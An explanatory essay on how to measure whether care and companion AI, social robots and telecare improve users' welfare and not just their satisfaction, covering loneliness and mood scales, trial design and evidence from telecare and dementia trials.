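# User satisfaction and welfare outcomes in long-term use of care and companion AI: how to tell whether a product people like also helps them

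## What satisfaction and welfare mean, and how each is measured

Care and companion AI keeps people company or helps to look after them. It includes companion chatbots, social robots and telecare. Companion chatbots are conversational AI systems that people use for company or emotional support, whether or not they were built for that. Social robots are physical machines that act as a pet, companion or conversation partner. Telecare is the sensors, alarms and remote monitoring that support people living at home. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. About 4% did so every day.

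The maker of a care or companion AI can learn in minutes whether people like it, but finding out whether it helps them takes longer and requires different measurements.

Joan, an invented but ordinary example, is 81, widowed, and lives alone. In January her son puts a companion chatbot on her tablet, and she talks to it most evenings. By July she rates it nine out of ten and would be annoyed to lose it. She is also as lonely as she was in January, judging by her answers to the same three questions both times.

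An evaluator can't conclude much from this yet. Without the chatbot, Joan might have grown lonelier over those months, in which case it helped. She might also have spent the evenings on the phone to her sister, in which case she may have lost something by using it. The three questions may not be sensitive enough to detect a small improvement, and she may have given the nine out of ten partly to be kind to her son. The evaluator would need to know how similar people got on without a chatbot, what the evening conversations replaced, how Joan was doing between January and July, and how far to trust each of the two numbers.

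Satisfaction is a user's favourable judgement of a product, such as a rating of how enjoyable, likeable or helpful it is. An approval measure is any sign that users like or want a product, including satisfaction ratings and behaviour such as continued use. A welfare outcome is a measure of how the user's life is going, apart from their opinion of the product, such as loneliness, depression, everyday function or time with others. Divergence means that approval is high or rising while welfare outcomes stay flat or worsen. Only a study that measures both approval and welfare can show it.

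### Approval measures

The simplest measure of approval is a rating given straight after use. Kirk and colleagues had people move three sliders from 0 to 100 after every conversation: dislike to like, boring to engaging, and unhelpful to helpful. Separate ratings are sensible because a chatbot can be engaging but unhelpful.

Longer questionnaires ask for more opinions about the agent, but they still don't measure welfare. *Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire* (Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues, 2025) presents an instrument developed over years with more than 100 researchers. Users rate their agreement, from −3 to +3, with statements such as that they like the agent, that it is boring (which is reverse-scored), or that they will use it again. The statements fall under nineteen headings, including trust and coherence. The heading closest to welfare is "user-agent alliance", which covers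 being in sync with the agent and working together for mutual benefit, but these statements also ask for opinions about the agent. A user could give a chatbot the best possible score even if it had not improved their life. This is not a flaw in a questionnaire about interactions, but it means a high score doesn't show that users are better off.

Technology-acceptance questionnaires derive from the technology acceptance model, which came out of efforts to get employees to use workplace computer systems. *Older adults' acceptance of a robot for partner dance-based exercise* describes the model as linking two beliefs, that a technology is useful and that it is easy to use, to a person's attitude, then to their intention to use it, and then to actual use. The Almere model adapts this model to older people and adds social factors. *Assessing acceptance of assistive social agent technology by older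 adults* (2010) found that the Almere model accounted for 59–79% of the variation in older adults' intention to use three social agents and 49–59% of the variation in their actual use. These figures are strong for a questionnaire, but the model is a theory of use and does not cover who ends up better off.

People can also fill in an acceptance questionnaire without having used the product. In *Acceptance of a Mobile Telepresence Robot, before Use*, older adults rated statements such as "Using this robot would be fun" before using the robot. *Stakeholder acceptance of a robot-assisted social training scenario for autistic children* relied on online descriptions and had to leave out the Almere items on anxiety and trust, because those only make sense after a real encounter. Researchers also use "acceptance", "acceptability" and "adoption" more or less interchangeably, and sometimes "user satisfaction"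 too, according to *Health Care Social Robots in the Age of Generative AI*. A claim that older people "accept" a robot is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what they were asked and when.

Retention, the share of users who still use a product after a month or a year, measures behaviour, so it isn't inflated by users' politeness. But people also keep using things out of habit or because they have already paid, and in a care home, staff may be the ones who switch the robot on. Staying in a paid study isn't retention in this sense. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, 91% of the people who began the conversations reached the last session, but they were paid £12 an hour plus bonuses for completed weeks.

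Economists prefer to measure how much people value a product in money. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Pre-Analysis Plan*, describe a French trial of daily personal conversations with generative AI. They ask participants, among other questions, how many euros they would want to go without generative AI for a week. This is willingness to accept payment, which, unlike willingness to pay, isn't limited by the person's budget. It measures the value of companionship only loosely, because the answer also covers whatever the person uses AI for at work. The primary outcomes are life satisfaction, loneliness and mood, while the price and a 0–10 rating of how pleasant the conversations were are secondary. Fréget and colleagues also noted in advance that if the conversations led people to brood on their problems, the price might rise even if well-being did not.

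### Three accounts of welfare

What counts as welfare depends on what makes a life go well, and philosophers usually group the answers into three types.

On the first account, welfare is pleasant experience. An evaluator who accepts this should measure how people feel across the whole day. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), survey guidance from an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, includes a diary version in which people record what they did and rate each activity from −3 (very unpleasant) to +3 (very pleasant). Joan's enjoyment of her chatbot is a real gain on this view, but twenty minutes is only about 2% of sixteen waking hours. Whether the chatbot improves her welfare overall therefore depends mostly on how she feels during the rest of the day and on what she would otherwise have done with those twenty minutes.

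On another account, a life goes well when a person gets what they want. The case for treating approval as a measure of welfare is strongest on this account, since Joan wants the chatbot and has it. But most defenders of the view count only what people would want if they were well informed, and give more weight to wants about one's life as a whole than to wants about this evening. An evaluator would then ask people at the start what they hoped for, such as more visits or someone to talk to at night, and check later whether they got it.

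On the third account, some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The usual examples are friendship, health, knowledge and independence. An evaluator using this account measures how often people are in contact with friends, whether they can wash and dress themselves, and how many days they spend in hospital.

The OECD also divides subjective well-being into three parts: feelings, evaluation of one's life, and eudaimonia, meaning a sense of purpose and of living well. These match the philosophers' accounts only roughly, because even the purpose question (whether the things you do are "worthwhile") relies on the respondent's own report. An evaluator can include at least one measure for each account. The philosophical dispute affects the result only if those measures move in different directions, in which case someone has to decide whose judgement of welfare counts.

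### Loneliness scales

Loneliness is the outcome a companion product should most obviously improve. The UK Office for National Statistics' *Measuring loneliness* (2018) defines it as an unwelcome feeling that comes from a mismatch between the relationships we have and the ones we want. Isolation is how little contact a person has. *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys* (Hughes, Waite and colleagues, 2004) compared the two among older Americans. Marital status, living arrangements and a few other rough markers of isolation were all related to loneliness in the expected direction, but none explained more than 5% of the variation in it, so loneliness and isolation need to be measured separately.

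Most studies use some version of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) Loneliness Scale. In the revised full version, people rate how often each of 20 statements fits them, from never (1) to often (4). Some statements describe loneliness, such as "There is no one I can turn to". Others describe its absence, such as "I feel part of a group of friends", and are scored in reverse, so "never" earns 4 points. Totals run from 20 to 80, and higher means lonelier. *Beyond contextual stressors*, a study of prison officers, reports that a later revision, Version 3, keeps that range but has "always" as its top answer and reverses nine items. An eight-item form runs from 8 to 32. *Network analysis of sleep disorders, anxiety, and loneliness*, which used it with older adults, describes six items worded towards loneliness and two worded the other way. Kirk and colleagues also used an eight-item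 form.

Hughes and colleagues needed a loneliness scale short enough for telephone interviews. They picked the three statements most closely related to the main factor in the long scale. One was about being left out, one was about isolation, and the third was "I am unhappy being so withdrawn". The third was awkward to ask by phone, so they replaced it with the next best, "I lack companionship". They turned the statements into questions and cut the answers from four to three because people in pretests could not keep four in mind. Researchers generally call the result the UCLA-3, but its correct name is the Three-Item Loneliness Scale. In August 2025 the ONS posted a notice correcting the name on its own web pages.

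Joan's answer sheet from January looks like this:

| Question | Joan's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| How often do you feel that you lack companionship? | Often | 3 |
| How often do you feel left out? | Hardly ever | 1 |
| How often do you feel isolated from others? | Often | 3 |
| Total (possible range 3 to 9) | | 7 |

If she had moved from "often" to "some of the time" on the last question by July, her score would have been 6. The scale has only seven possible totals, so she could feel somewhat less isolated and still tick "often".

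The short scale agrees fairly well with the long one. The two correlated at .82 among 229 people in Chicago, though those people had four answer options instead of three. But the short scale can't show much improvement in people who start near its lowest score. The 2,182 older Americans who took the three-option version averaged 3.89, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) of 1.34. Because the lowest possible score is 3, a product that eliminated loneliness in that group would lower the average by only 0.89 points, or two thirds of a standard deviation. Most of the group was not very lonely to begin with, which is a good reason to test companion products on people who are lonely when they join.

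Reported percentages of "lonely" people also need careful reading, because they depend on the cutoff score. *Increased prevalence of loneliness and associated risk factors during the COVID-19 pandemic*, which used Canadian data, counted anyone scoring 5 or more. *Social connection and sociodemographic predictors of stroke caregivers' burden* used a cutoff of 6, so it would not count someone who scored 5. The ONS accepts no standard threshold and recommends comparing average scores. It also advises surveyors to keep the word "loneliness" out of the introduction and to ask the direct question, "How often do you feel lonely?", after the other three, because changing the order changed the results in its own tests.

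### Mood, depression, contact and life as a whole

The WHO-5 Well-Being Index is a short measure of positive mood. In the World Health Organization's official version (WHO, 2024), people rate how often five statements applied to them over the past two weeks, including "I have felt calm and relaxed" and "I woke up feeling fresh and rested". Each answer scores from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time). The final score is the sum of the five answers multiplied by four, so it ranges from 0 to 100, and higher is better. Someone who answers 3, 3, 2, 2 and 3 has a raw total of 13 and a final score of 52, just above the suggested warning line of 50. *Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being*, a study of hospital employees, uses 10 points as the threshold for a clinically relevant change. One step on one statement changes the final score by 4 points, so a person has to improve by three steps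 in total to reach that threshold.

Depression items are scored in the opposite direction, so higher scores are worse. The two core items of the Patient Health Questionnaire, the PHQ-2, are "Little interest or pleasure in doing things" and "Feeling down, depressed or hopeless". People report how often each has bothered them over two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), and the OECD treats a total of 3 or more out of 6 as a sign of risk. The PHQ-4 adds two anxiety items and has a maximum score of 12. Studies that have room for more questions can use an eight-item version. A high score on any of these screening tools is a reason to look further, but it is not a diagnosis.

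Many studies of ageing measure contact with other people using the six-item Lubben Social Network Scale. The PhenX Toolkit's *Social Support* (2016), part of a catalogue of standard research measures, reprints it in full. Three items cover how many relatives the person sees or hears from at least once a month, can talk to about private matters, and could call on for help. The other three cover the same for friends. Each item scores from 0 for "none" to 5 for "nine or more", and a total below 12 out of 30 suggests a risk of isolation. The scale is coarse, so it can miss a chatbot gradually crowding out friends or relatives. If Joan's sister used to ring every week and now rings once a month, Joan's answer to the contact question stays the same. Fréget and colleagues instead use measures that can change within a month. They have people count the lunches and dinners they ate alone in the past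 seven days, and the times they met friends or relatives from outside the household.

Surveys measure life satisfaction with a single question, "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", answered on a scale from 0 to 10. The OECD recommends this question for surveys with room for only one item on well-being, and its figures show that 89% of member countries collect it in official statistics. Its breadth is a drawback in a product trial because health, money and family all affect the answer, so a chatbot would need to have a considerable effect for the trial to detect it.

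Questions about how people felt yesterday ("How about happy?", "How about sad?") have a different problem, because yesterday may have been unusual. The OECD judges its own set of these questions unsuitable for surveys of fewer than 2,000 people. A trial with fifty people per group would do better to ask participants about their feelings on many days.

### When the person cannot answer

All of these scales require a person to read or hear a question, think back over the past two weeks and choose an answer. Dementia impairs these abilities, and people with dementia are among the main intended users of social robots.

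A relative or care worker can answer for someone as a proxy, but the ONS advises against this outright for loneliness because the feeling is private. But refusing proxies leaves out people who can't answer for themselves. In the survey that Hughes and colleagues used, 344 of the 3,008 people selected for the loneliness questions had a proxy because they were too ill or incapacitated to do the interview themselves, and all 344 were left out of the loneliness figures.

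Dementia researchers mostly combine the person's own answers with a carer's. The Quality of Life in Alzheimer's Disease scale has 13 items, on matters such as mood, friends and doing things for fun, each rated from poor (1) to excellent (4). The person answers if they can, and a carer fills in a matching form. Carers tend to give lower ratings than the people they care for, partly because their own exhaustion affects their judgment. A trial should therefore never switch from one respondent to the other halfway through, because changing from the person to the carer could lower the scores even if the person's quality of life stayed the same. To measure depression with the Cornell scale, a clinician interviews both the carer and the person, then rates 19 signs.

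For people in late dementia, researchers record smiles, alertness, agitation and other signs of distress over a fixed number of minutes. If a resident smiles while stroking a robot seal, that shows enjoyment of the seal and counts as a measure of satisfaction. To measure welfare, the observer has to return when the robot has been put away, and ideally should not know which residents had it. A care worker's remark that the robot is wonderful is evidence of the care worker's own satisfaction, and may reflect a quieter afternoon for the staff.

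### Why approval and welfare can separate

There are several ways for a product to score well on approval and do little or nothing for welfare:

- New things are interesting because they are new. First-week ratings pick up that interest, which may be gone by the time anyone measures loneliness again.
- Liking and wanting can come apart. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. People may go on opening an app they enjoy less and less, as Kirk and colleagues saw signs of over four weeks, or they may enjoy every session, feel no pull to come back, and so never use it enough to benefit.
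- Displacement is time or effort given to a product that would otherwise have gone to other people or activities. An evening with a chatbot can be pleasant and still leave the week with less company in it.
- A product may do some good while taking the place of something that would have done more. If a care home buys robots with the money for a visiting scheme, the residents can't mark the robots down for visits they never had.
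- People are polite to researchers, and more so to anyone they depend on for care. In the four-week trial, 93% of participants agreed that they had enjoyed the study, which is nice to hear, but the researchers were also paying them.
- People adapt to poor circumstances. Somebody who has had few visitors for years may expect very little, and give a modest product high marks. Adaptation can distort welfare outcomes as well: loneliness depends partly on the relationships a person wants, so a score can improve because they have stopped hoping for company.

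Of these reasons, only politeness makes the approval figure itself wrong. The others can operate even when every answer is honest, so removing them takes a comparison rather than a better questionnaire.

### Reading a trial

Suppose 200 lonely people who live alone join a twelve-week randomised trial. A computer picks 100 of them at random to receive a companion chatbot, and the other 100 get a paper diary. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences, so researchers can attribute a later difference between them to what each group received. The diary is the comparator, which is what the other group gets. If the comparator had been nothing, usual care, a soft toy, a person or another chatbot, the researchers would have answered a different question.

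At week twelve, all 200 people fill in the UCLA-3. The chatbot group averages 5.8 and the diary group 6.0, a difference of 0.2 points in the chatbot's favour. Thirty people in the chatbot group stopped using the chatbot in the second week. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not people did what the researchers asked, so it includes those thirty people and is still 0.2 points.

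Random assignment made the two groups alike, and dropping the quitters undoes that, even though they hardly used the chatbot. If the quitters averaged 6.7 and the seventy who carried on averaged 5.4, dropping the quitters triples the chatbot's advantage, to 0.6 points. But the quitters may have been the loneliest people in their group from the start, while the diary group still contains all of its loneliest people. Attrition, the loss of participants before a study ends, causes the same problem when those who leave differ from those who stay. This invented trial has no attrition, because even the quitters answered the final questionnaire, but most real trials lose some participants.

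A difference of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale is hard to interpret and cannot be compared directly with a change on the WHO-5, so researchers divide the difference by the outcome's standard deviation. If the standard deviation here is 1.5 points, the effect is 0.2 ÷ 1.5, or 0.13 SD.

The result also depends on chance. Another 200 people would have given a slightly different answer, and the 95% confidence interval expresses how different. Researchers calculate it so that, over many repeated studies, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. Here it runs from a 0.6-point fall in loneliness to a 0.2-point rise (0.41 SD better to 0.14 SD worse), so the chatbot may have helped noticeably, done nothing, or done slight harm. Without the thirty quitters, the interval runs from a fall of 1.1 points to a fall of 0.1. Because that interval excludes zero, a press release could announce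 that the chatbot reduces loneliness.

If the chatbot group also rated its product eight out of ten and the diary group rated theirs five, approval would be clearly higher for the chatbot. This still wouldn't count as divergence, because the loneliness result is too imprecise to show that loneliness didn't change. A trial with 100 people per group has a four-in-five chance of detecting a true effect only if that effect is about 0.4 SD or larger. Fréget and colleagues plan for 8,000 people to finish their trial, which by their calculation lowers that threshold to about 0.06 SD, or less than a tenth of a point on this scale. If a trial of that size found no change in loneliness, an average benefit large enough for anyone to notice would be unlikely.

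## Choosing outcomes: what telecare and home-monitoring trials learned from records and carers

People who use telecare often didn't choose it. A council may pay for a fall detector hoping to avoid a hospital stay or a care home place, and a daughter may want it so she can stop worrying at work. The 84-year-old who uses it can like it even if neither the council nor her daughter gets what they hoped for. Researchers who test telecare therefore rely heavily on outcomes that don't depend on the user's opinion.

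Hospital admissions and moves into residential care are the easiest outcomes to collect, because hospitals and councils record them with or without a trial. Falls are harder to count because many go unrecorded. A carer can rate how well the person manages everyday tasks such as washing and dressing. Carers also have outcomes of their own. Beynon, Hirani and colleagues (2012), in *The impact on carers of individuals with social care needs*, list what carers worry about: leaving the person alone, the person coming to harm, and an emergency in the house while they are out. In a care home, staff workload matters too, and an evaluator can measure it as the minutes a device saves or adds. Cost matters to whoever is choosing between the device and an alternative.

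These outcomes are only indirect signs of welfare, and some can mislead. If an alarm gets someone with pneumonia into hospital when she would otherwise have stayed at home, it has helped her, but it has also added an admission to the records.

### The Whole System Demonstrator

In 2006 England's Department of Health set up pilot schemes in Cornwall, Kent and the London borough of Newham, partly to find out whether telecare reduced the use of health and social services. *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services* (Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues, 2013) reports the resulting trial of 2,600 people. Their average age was 75, and they had needs such as difficulty moving about, a history of falls, or a carer who was struggling. The researchers randomised general practices, so all participants from one practice were in the same group. The telecare group got a base unit, a pendant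 alarm and about four other devices each, such as bed sensors and smoke detectors, and a monitoring centre responded to alerts day and night. The control group got usual care, which could include a pendant alarm.

The records for the following twelve months looked like this:

| Outcome over 12 months | Telecare | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| People with at least one hospital admission | 46.8% | 49.2% |
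| Emergency admissions per person | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Admissions for falls per person | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Days in hospital per person | 8.65 | 8.48 |
| People who moved permanently into a care home | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| Weeks of home care per person | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Deaths | 8.7% | 8.9% |
| Hospital cost per person | £2,846 | £2,604 |
| Social care cost per person | £4,210 | £4,287 |

The 95% confidence intervals for these differences all include zero. The primary outcome was the share of people with at least one hospital admission, which was 4.8% lower in the telecare group in relative terms, with an interval from 12.9% lower to 3.2% higher. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a change of 17.5%. The interval excludes a benefit that large, but a reduction of 10% remains possible.

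The conclusion on admissions also depended on how the statisticians adjusted for initial differences between the groups. The result was statistically significant (p = 0.042) when they adjusted for age, health, earlier use of services and a few other characteristics. It was not significant without adjustment (p = 0.211), or when they adjusted for a single score that predicts emergency admissions (p = 0.202). Steventon and colleagues published all three results, including the two that a supplier could have left out of its advertising, and concluded that there was no convincing effect.

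The care home figures are much less informative. Only about 3% of people in either group moved into a care home, and the interval runs from a 45% reduction to a 43% increase. Telecare could not have kept many people out of care homes, because so few were likely to enter one.

*The effect of telecare on the quality of life and psychological well-being* (Hirani, Beynon and colleagues, 2014) covers 1,189 people from the trial who also completed questionnaires at the start. The researchers tried to survey them again at four and twelve months. Mental health scores on a 12-item health survey were about 3 points better with telecare (43.7 against 40.5). The standard error implies a confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 5.5 points. Anxiety was no lower, although reassurance is one of the main reasons for installing telecare. There was also no difference on the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire that turns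 a person's health into a single number, where 1 is full health.

This is the most encouraging result from the telecare trial, but it may not hold up. It was the only one of six outcomes to reach significance, and with six tests, one significant result could easily be due to chance. Participants also knew which group they were in. Among those who gave a reason for withdrawing, 12% said they no longer wanted to be in the control group, and some who stayed may have felt the same way and given gloomier answers as a result. By twelve months, 31% of the telecare group and 40% of the usual-care group had not returned the questionnaire, though those who withdrew had started with similar scores to those who stayed. Service records have a big practical advantage here, because they still include participants who are tired of filling in forms. The researchers had these records for 93% of the people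 in the main trial.

### Cost per quality-adjusted life year

Health economists combine length and quality of life in the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and a year at an EQ-5D score of 0.5 counts as half. Dividing the extra cost of a service by the extra QALYs it produces gives a cost per QALY, which a health service can use to compare things as different as a fall detector and a hip replacement. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence generally uses a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY.

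Telecare in the Whole System Demonstrator trial cost £297,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) gained. Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, reported that care for each telecare participant, including equipment and monitoring, cost £1,014 a year more than usual care. Together, these figures imply a gain of about 0.0034 QALYs per person per year, or roughly 30 hours of full health. At that cost, telecare would have needed to add about twelve days of full health a year to meet the threshold of £30,000 per QALY. The economists estimated a 16% chance that it was cost-effective at that threshold.

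The ratio is this high mostly because it divides the extra cost by a health gain close to zero, so the exact figure doesn't mean much. A slightly smaller gain would have doubled it. The extra cost and the gain, reported separately, are more useful to a council than the ratio.

### What the users thought

Neither of the telecare papers reports how satisfied users were, so their results cannot show whether satisfaction and welfare diverged. The programme developed a satisfaction questionnaire, but only people in a separate telehealth trial filled it in. *A comprehensive evaluation of the impact of telemonitoring* (Bower, Cartwright and colleagues, 2011) defines telecare as automatic, passive monitoring, and telehealth as the exchange of data between patients and a health professional. In practice, telehealth patients take their own blood pressure or blood sugar at home and send in the reading.

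The Service User Technology Acceptability Questionnaire (SUTAQ) has 22 statements, which users rate from 1 to 6. *Quantifying beliefs regarding telehealth* (Hirani, Rixon and colleagues, 2016) reports the responses of 478 people with diabetes, heart failure or chronic lung disease after about four months of telehealth. They were generally satisfied, thought the equipment improved their care, and had few worries about privacy, but they were undecided about whether it could replace their usual care.

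These beliefs about the equipment were mostly unrelated to quality of life as measured by the EQ-5D, although some were associated with anxiety and depression. A satisfaction score would therefore have been a poor substitute for a quality-of-life measure in this group. But it did help predict who would later reject the equipment, as a one-point rise in satisfaction roughly halved the odds of rejection.

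The telehealth trial also compared users' welfare with that of people receiving usual care. *Effect of telehealth on quality of life and psychological outcomes*, by Cartwright, Hirani and colleagues, found that telehealth did not improve quality of life, anxiety or depression over twelve months. Users liked it but were no better off, which is divergence. The satisfaction ratings are a little inflated, however, because the 478 people who gave them had all kept the equipment for at least 90 days, and more than 13% of telehealth users had actively rejected it within three or four months. *Exploring barriers to participation and adoption of telehealth and telecare* (2012) reports interviews by researchers on the programme with people who had refused or withdrawn, a sensible addition to any study that takes its ratings from those who stayed.

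*Telecare for Diabetes, CHF or COPD*, a smaller trial in New Zealand, had more mixed results. It followed 171 patients for three to six months, 98 of whom entered their readings into a device for nurses to check each day. The patients were "universally positive", and many felt safer and more cared for. Quality of life, the primary outcome, did not change significantly, and neither did hospital use or cost, but anxiety and depression both fell. Telecare therefore appears to have helped if the trial is judged by mood, but not if it is judged by quality of life. One of the three sites refused to have a usual-care group because staff there thought it unethical, so its patients could not be compared with a control group.

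### ATTILA: two years with dementia at home

ATTILA (Assistive Technology and Telecare to maintain Independent Living At home) recruited people who were much closer to needing residential care. Howard, Gathercole and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living*, randomised 495 people in England with dementia or suspected dementia (average age 81). After a professional assessed each person's needs, the 248 people in the full-package group got the devices the assessment indicated, including reminders and safety sensors. The other 247 could have only basic equipment, such as smoke and carbon monoxide detectors and a pendant alarm. The trial therefore tested the effect of adding further devices to the basic equipment.

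The researchers had named time to residential care and cost-effectiveness as their primary outcomes in the trial's published plan, *Does telecare prolong community living in dementia?* During the trial, 200 people went into care. Howard and colleagues reported a hazard ratio of 0.75, meaning that people still at home moved into care at a 25% lower rate with the full package. The confidence interval (0.58 to 1.01) only just included 1, which would mean no difference, so the result looked almost like a success.

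But the full-package group was, by chance, less impaired at the start. They managed everyday activities a little better and scored higher on a memory test (18.7 against 16.9 out of 30). After the researchers adjusted for ability in everyday activities, which strongly predicted who would go into care, the hazard ratio rose to 0.84, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.12. They had planned the trial to detect a fall in care home entry from 50% to 35%, a hazard ratio of about 0.62, which is just outside the interval. As in the Whole System Demonstrator, the hoped-for benefit is unlikely, but a smaller one is quite possible and could be worth having from a device that costs a few hundred pounds.

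The reasons people moved make the result harder to interpret. Fewer people in the full-package group moved because they could no longer manage everyday activities (14 compared with 29) or because of wandering (5 compared with 13). More moved because of worries about safety (12 compared with 4), which the devices should have reduced. The numbers are small, so chance may explain some of this. Howard and colleagues suggest that the full package may have made families more aware of danger. For example, a son who gets an alert whenever his father opens the front door at 3 a.m. might start looking at care homes, even if his father has been doing this for years.

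The same problem affects any count of incidents. A device that detects falls will increase the number of known falls, so a trial that counts reported falls could make a good detector look harmful. It's safer to count events that are equally likely to be noticed in both groups, such as broken hips. In ATTILA, almost the same number of people in each group had a fall recorded as a serious adverse event (86 and 88).

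The people with dementia rated their own quality of life lower with the full package, by 0.088 on the EQ-5D at two years. This is a little above 0.074, which the researchers counted as the smallest important difference. Over the two years it added up to 0.105 fewer QALYs, or about 38 days of full health. Carers' ratings of the same people's quality of life showed no difference between the groups.

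These results do not establish that the devices made people miserable, because many of the participants' own ratings were missing by then, the QALY figures did not adjust for where each group had started, and the change in ratings since the start did not differ between the groups. Harm is still plausible. Researchers also spent time in some of the homes, and Gathercole, Bradley and colleagues (2021) conclude in the full trial report, *Assistive technology and telecare to maintain independent living at home*, that the technology sometimes averted a crisis but also disrupted people's everyday lives.

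Over 24 weeks, the two groups of carers also did not differ in depression, anxiety or scores on the Zarit Burden Interview, a standard questionnaire about the strain of looking after someone. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. *The impact of assistive technology on burden and psychological well‐being* reports that the researchers chose the size of the trial to suit the care home outcome and set no target number of carers. Six months is also a short time in the course of dementia, and a carer may need the most help in the second year.

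The devices and their installation cost only £322 per person for the full package, against £214 for the basic one. Total health and social care costs were £909 lower with the full package, but the interval runs from a saving of £5,336 to an extra cost of £3,345, so the saving is too uncertain to budget for. The researchers also planned to give carers a technology acceptance questionnaire, but the main paper reports no scores from it, and those scores would have measured carers' acceptance rather than users' satisfaction. ATTILA is good evidence that the full package did little for welfare, but it cannot show that satisfaction and welfare diverged.

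### Staff time in a Japanese care home

In a care home, a device also has to fit into the staff's work. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes fieldwork in a Japanese home that was trying out three robots: Hug, a machine for lifting residents; Paro, a robot seal; and Pepper, a small humanoid that led exercise sessions. The robots were meant to take over some of the work so that staff would have more time for the residents.

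Wright saw mostly the reverse, with care work coming to involve more handling of machines and less contact with people. Staff had to fetch the robots, set them up, clean them, supervise them and put them away. They gave up on the lifting machine within days because wheeling it from room to room took too long and left them less time to talk to residents. When Pepper led the exercises, a care worker still had to stand beside it and copy its movements so that the residents would join in.

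This was one home, with no comparison group and no scores for satisfaction or welfare, so it can't show that the two diverge or establish the average effect of care robots, but it does show what to measure. A manufacturer who times only the lift will report a saving. An evaluator should time the whole job, from fetching the machine to putting it back. The evaluator should also record how many minutes staff spend talking with residents on days with and without the robot, because residents gain nothing if it saves ten minutes and the home then cuts ten minutes of staffing.

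### Were the devices badly targeted, or out of date?

Supporters of telecare can reasonably reply that the trials gave the wrong devices to the wrong people. Only 23% of the telecare group in the Whole System Demonstrator got a fall detector, so an effect on falls was unlikely. One part of this objection doesn't apply to ATTILA, where 40% of participants went into care, so there was plenty of room for improvement. But 72% of them had a low risk of wandering and half had a low risk of accidents at home. *Differences in assistive technology installed for people with dementia living at home* defines "low" as few or no relevant incidents. The devices people received were also a poor match for their assessed needs. Of 888 devices installed for the full-package group, 12 were for communication and four were for leisure, so it's not surprising that the package did little for anyone's enjoyment of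 life.

Howard and colleagues accept that the poor matching may be a major limitation, and add that English councils provide telecare this way in practice. I think this makes the trial's result conclusive for a council that plans to carry on as before, but not for one that is willing to do the matching properly. That council would need a different trial, which recruits only people who have, say, left the house at night in the past month, and gives everyone in the device group a door sensor and someone to respond to it.

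The equipment in these trials is also old. People joined the Whole System Demonstrator in 2008 and 2009 and ATTILA between 2013 and 2016, so neither trial can show whether current AI monitoring or a conversational voice assistant works. Cheaper equipment alone would not have made the older system cost-effective. When the economists assumed lower prices for both equipment and support, the cost per QALY was still £161,000. A newer system would have to improve people's health or reduce their need for care by much more than the old one did.

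The evidence that companies offer for newer systems is often weaker. *The Impact on Ambulance Mobilisations of an Increasing Age Profile* comes from a research programme funded by Tunstall, which also made the base units in the Whole System Demonstrator. It follows users of a more proactive and personalised service in Spain over several years, without randomisation. It also cites a survey in which users reported feeling safer and more self-sufficient. Feeling safer has some value, but the patients in New Zealand also felt safer, with no measurable change in their quality of life or hospital use. Newer systems need the same test as the older ones, with a comparison group and outcomes from records.

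### A procedure for choosing the outcomes

Suppose a council is considering bed sensors that wake a live-in carer when someone with dementia gets up at night. An evaluator could choose the outcomes like this:

1. Write down what the buyer is paying for, and make that the primary outcome. The council hopes that fewer people will move into care homes, so time to residential care is the obvious choice.
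2. Check how often the event happens without the device. If 40% of similar people enter care within two years, a trial can detect a worthwhile improvement. If it's 3% in one year, recruit people at higher risk or choose a more common event.
3. Check that the device doesn't change the counting. The sensors will reveal night-time wandering that nobody would notice in the comparison group, so count injuries that need hospital treatment instead.
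4. Add two or three secondary outcomes. For the bed sensors these could be quality of life as the person with dementia rates it, night-time injuries, and the total cost to the council, the health service and the family.
5. Choose one measure for the carer and collect it for as long as the primary outcome. Here it might be hours of sleep, because a sensor that keeps one person safe by waking another several times a night has a cost that the hospital's records won't show. In a care home, use staff minutes.
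6. Ask everyone who got the device how satisfied they are, including those who had it taken out. Without this the trial can't show divergence.
7. Before any results come in, fix the date of the main comparison and list the starting differences that the analysis will adjust for. In dementia, everyday function should be on that list.

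## Choosing a comparison for a robot: soft toys, human visits and usual care

After choosing the outcomes, an evaluator has to decide what the comparison group will get. In the telecare trials, the comparison group got usual care or basic equipment. The choice is harder with a robot because someone has to deliver it, explain it and collect it later, and a lonely person may benefit from those visits as much as from the robot.

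Many robot studies use no comparison and test only whether older people accept the robot, which they nearly always do. *Methodologies Used to Study the Feasibility, Usability, Efficacy, and Effectiveness* (Mahmoudi Asl, Molinari Ulate and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 33 papers on 23 social robots. Of the 17 papers that assessed feasibility, meaning whether the robot worked as intended in its setting, 16 reported that the robots were acceptable.

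Several studies found better mood or more social interaction among users, and one found less loneliness, but four found no significant effect on depression and four found none on quality of life. Only one study found a clear gain in quality of life. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* reports that this study compared nine people who had sessions with PARO, a robot seal, to nine who went to a reading group.

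### What acceptance shows

In these papers, "acceptable" mostly means that people who had tried a robot gave favourable answers in a questionnaire or an interview. Mahmoudi Asl and colleagues left out studies in which people gave opinions without encountering the robot, so this is better evidence than a survey of people who had only read about one. It shows that older people will have the robot in the room and use it, which is necessary for it to help them.

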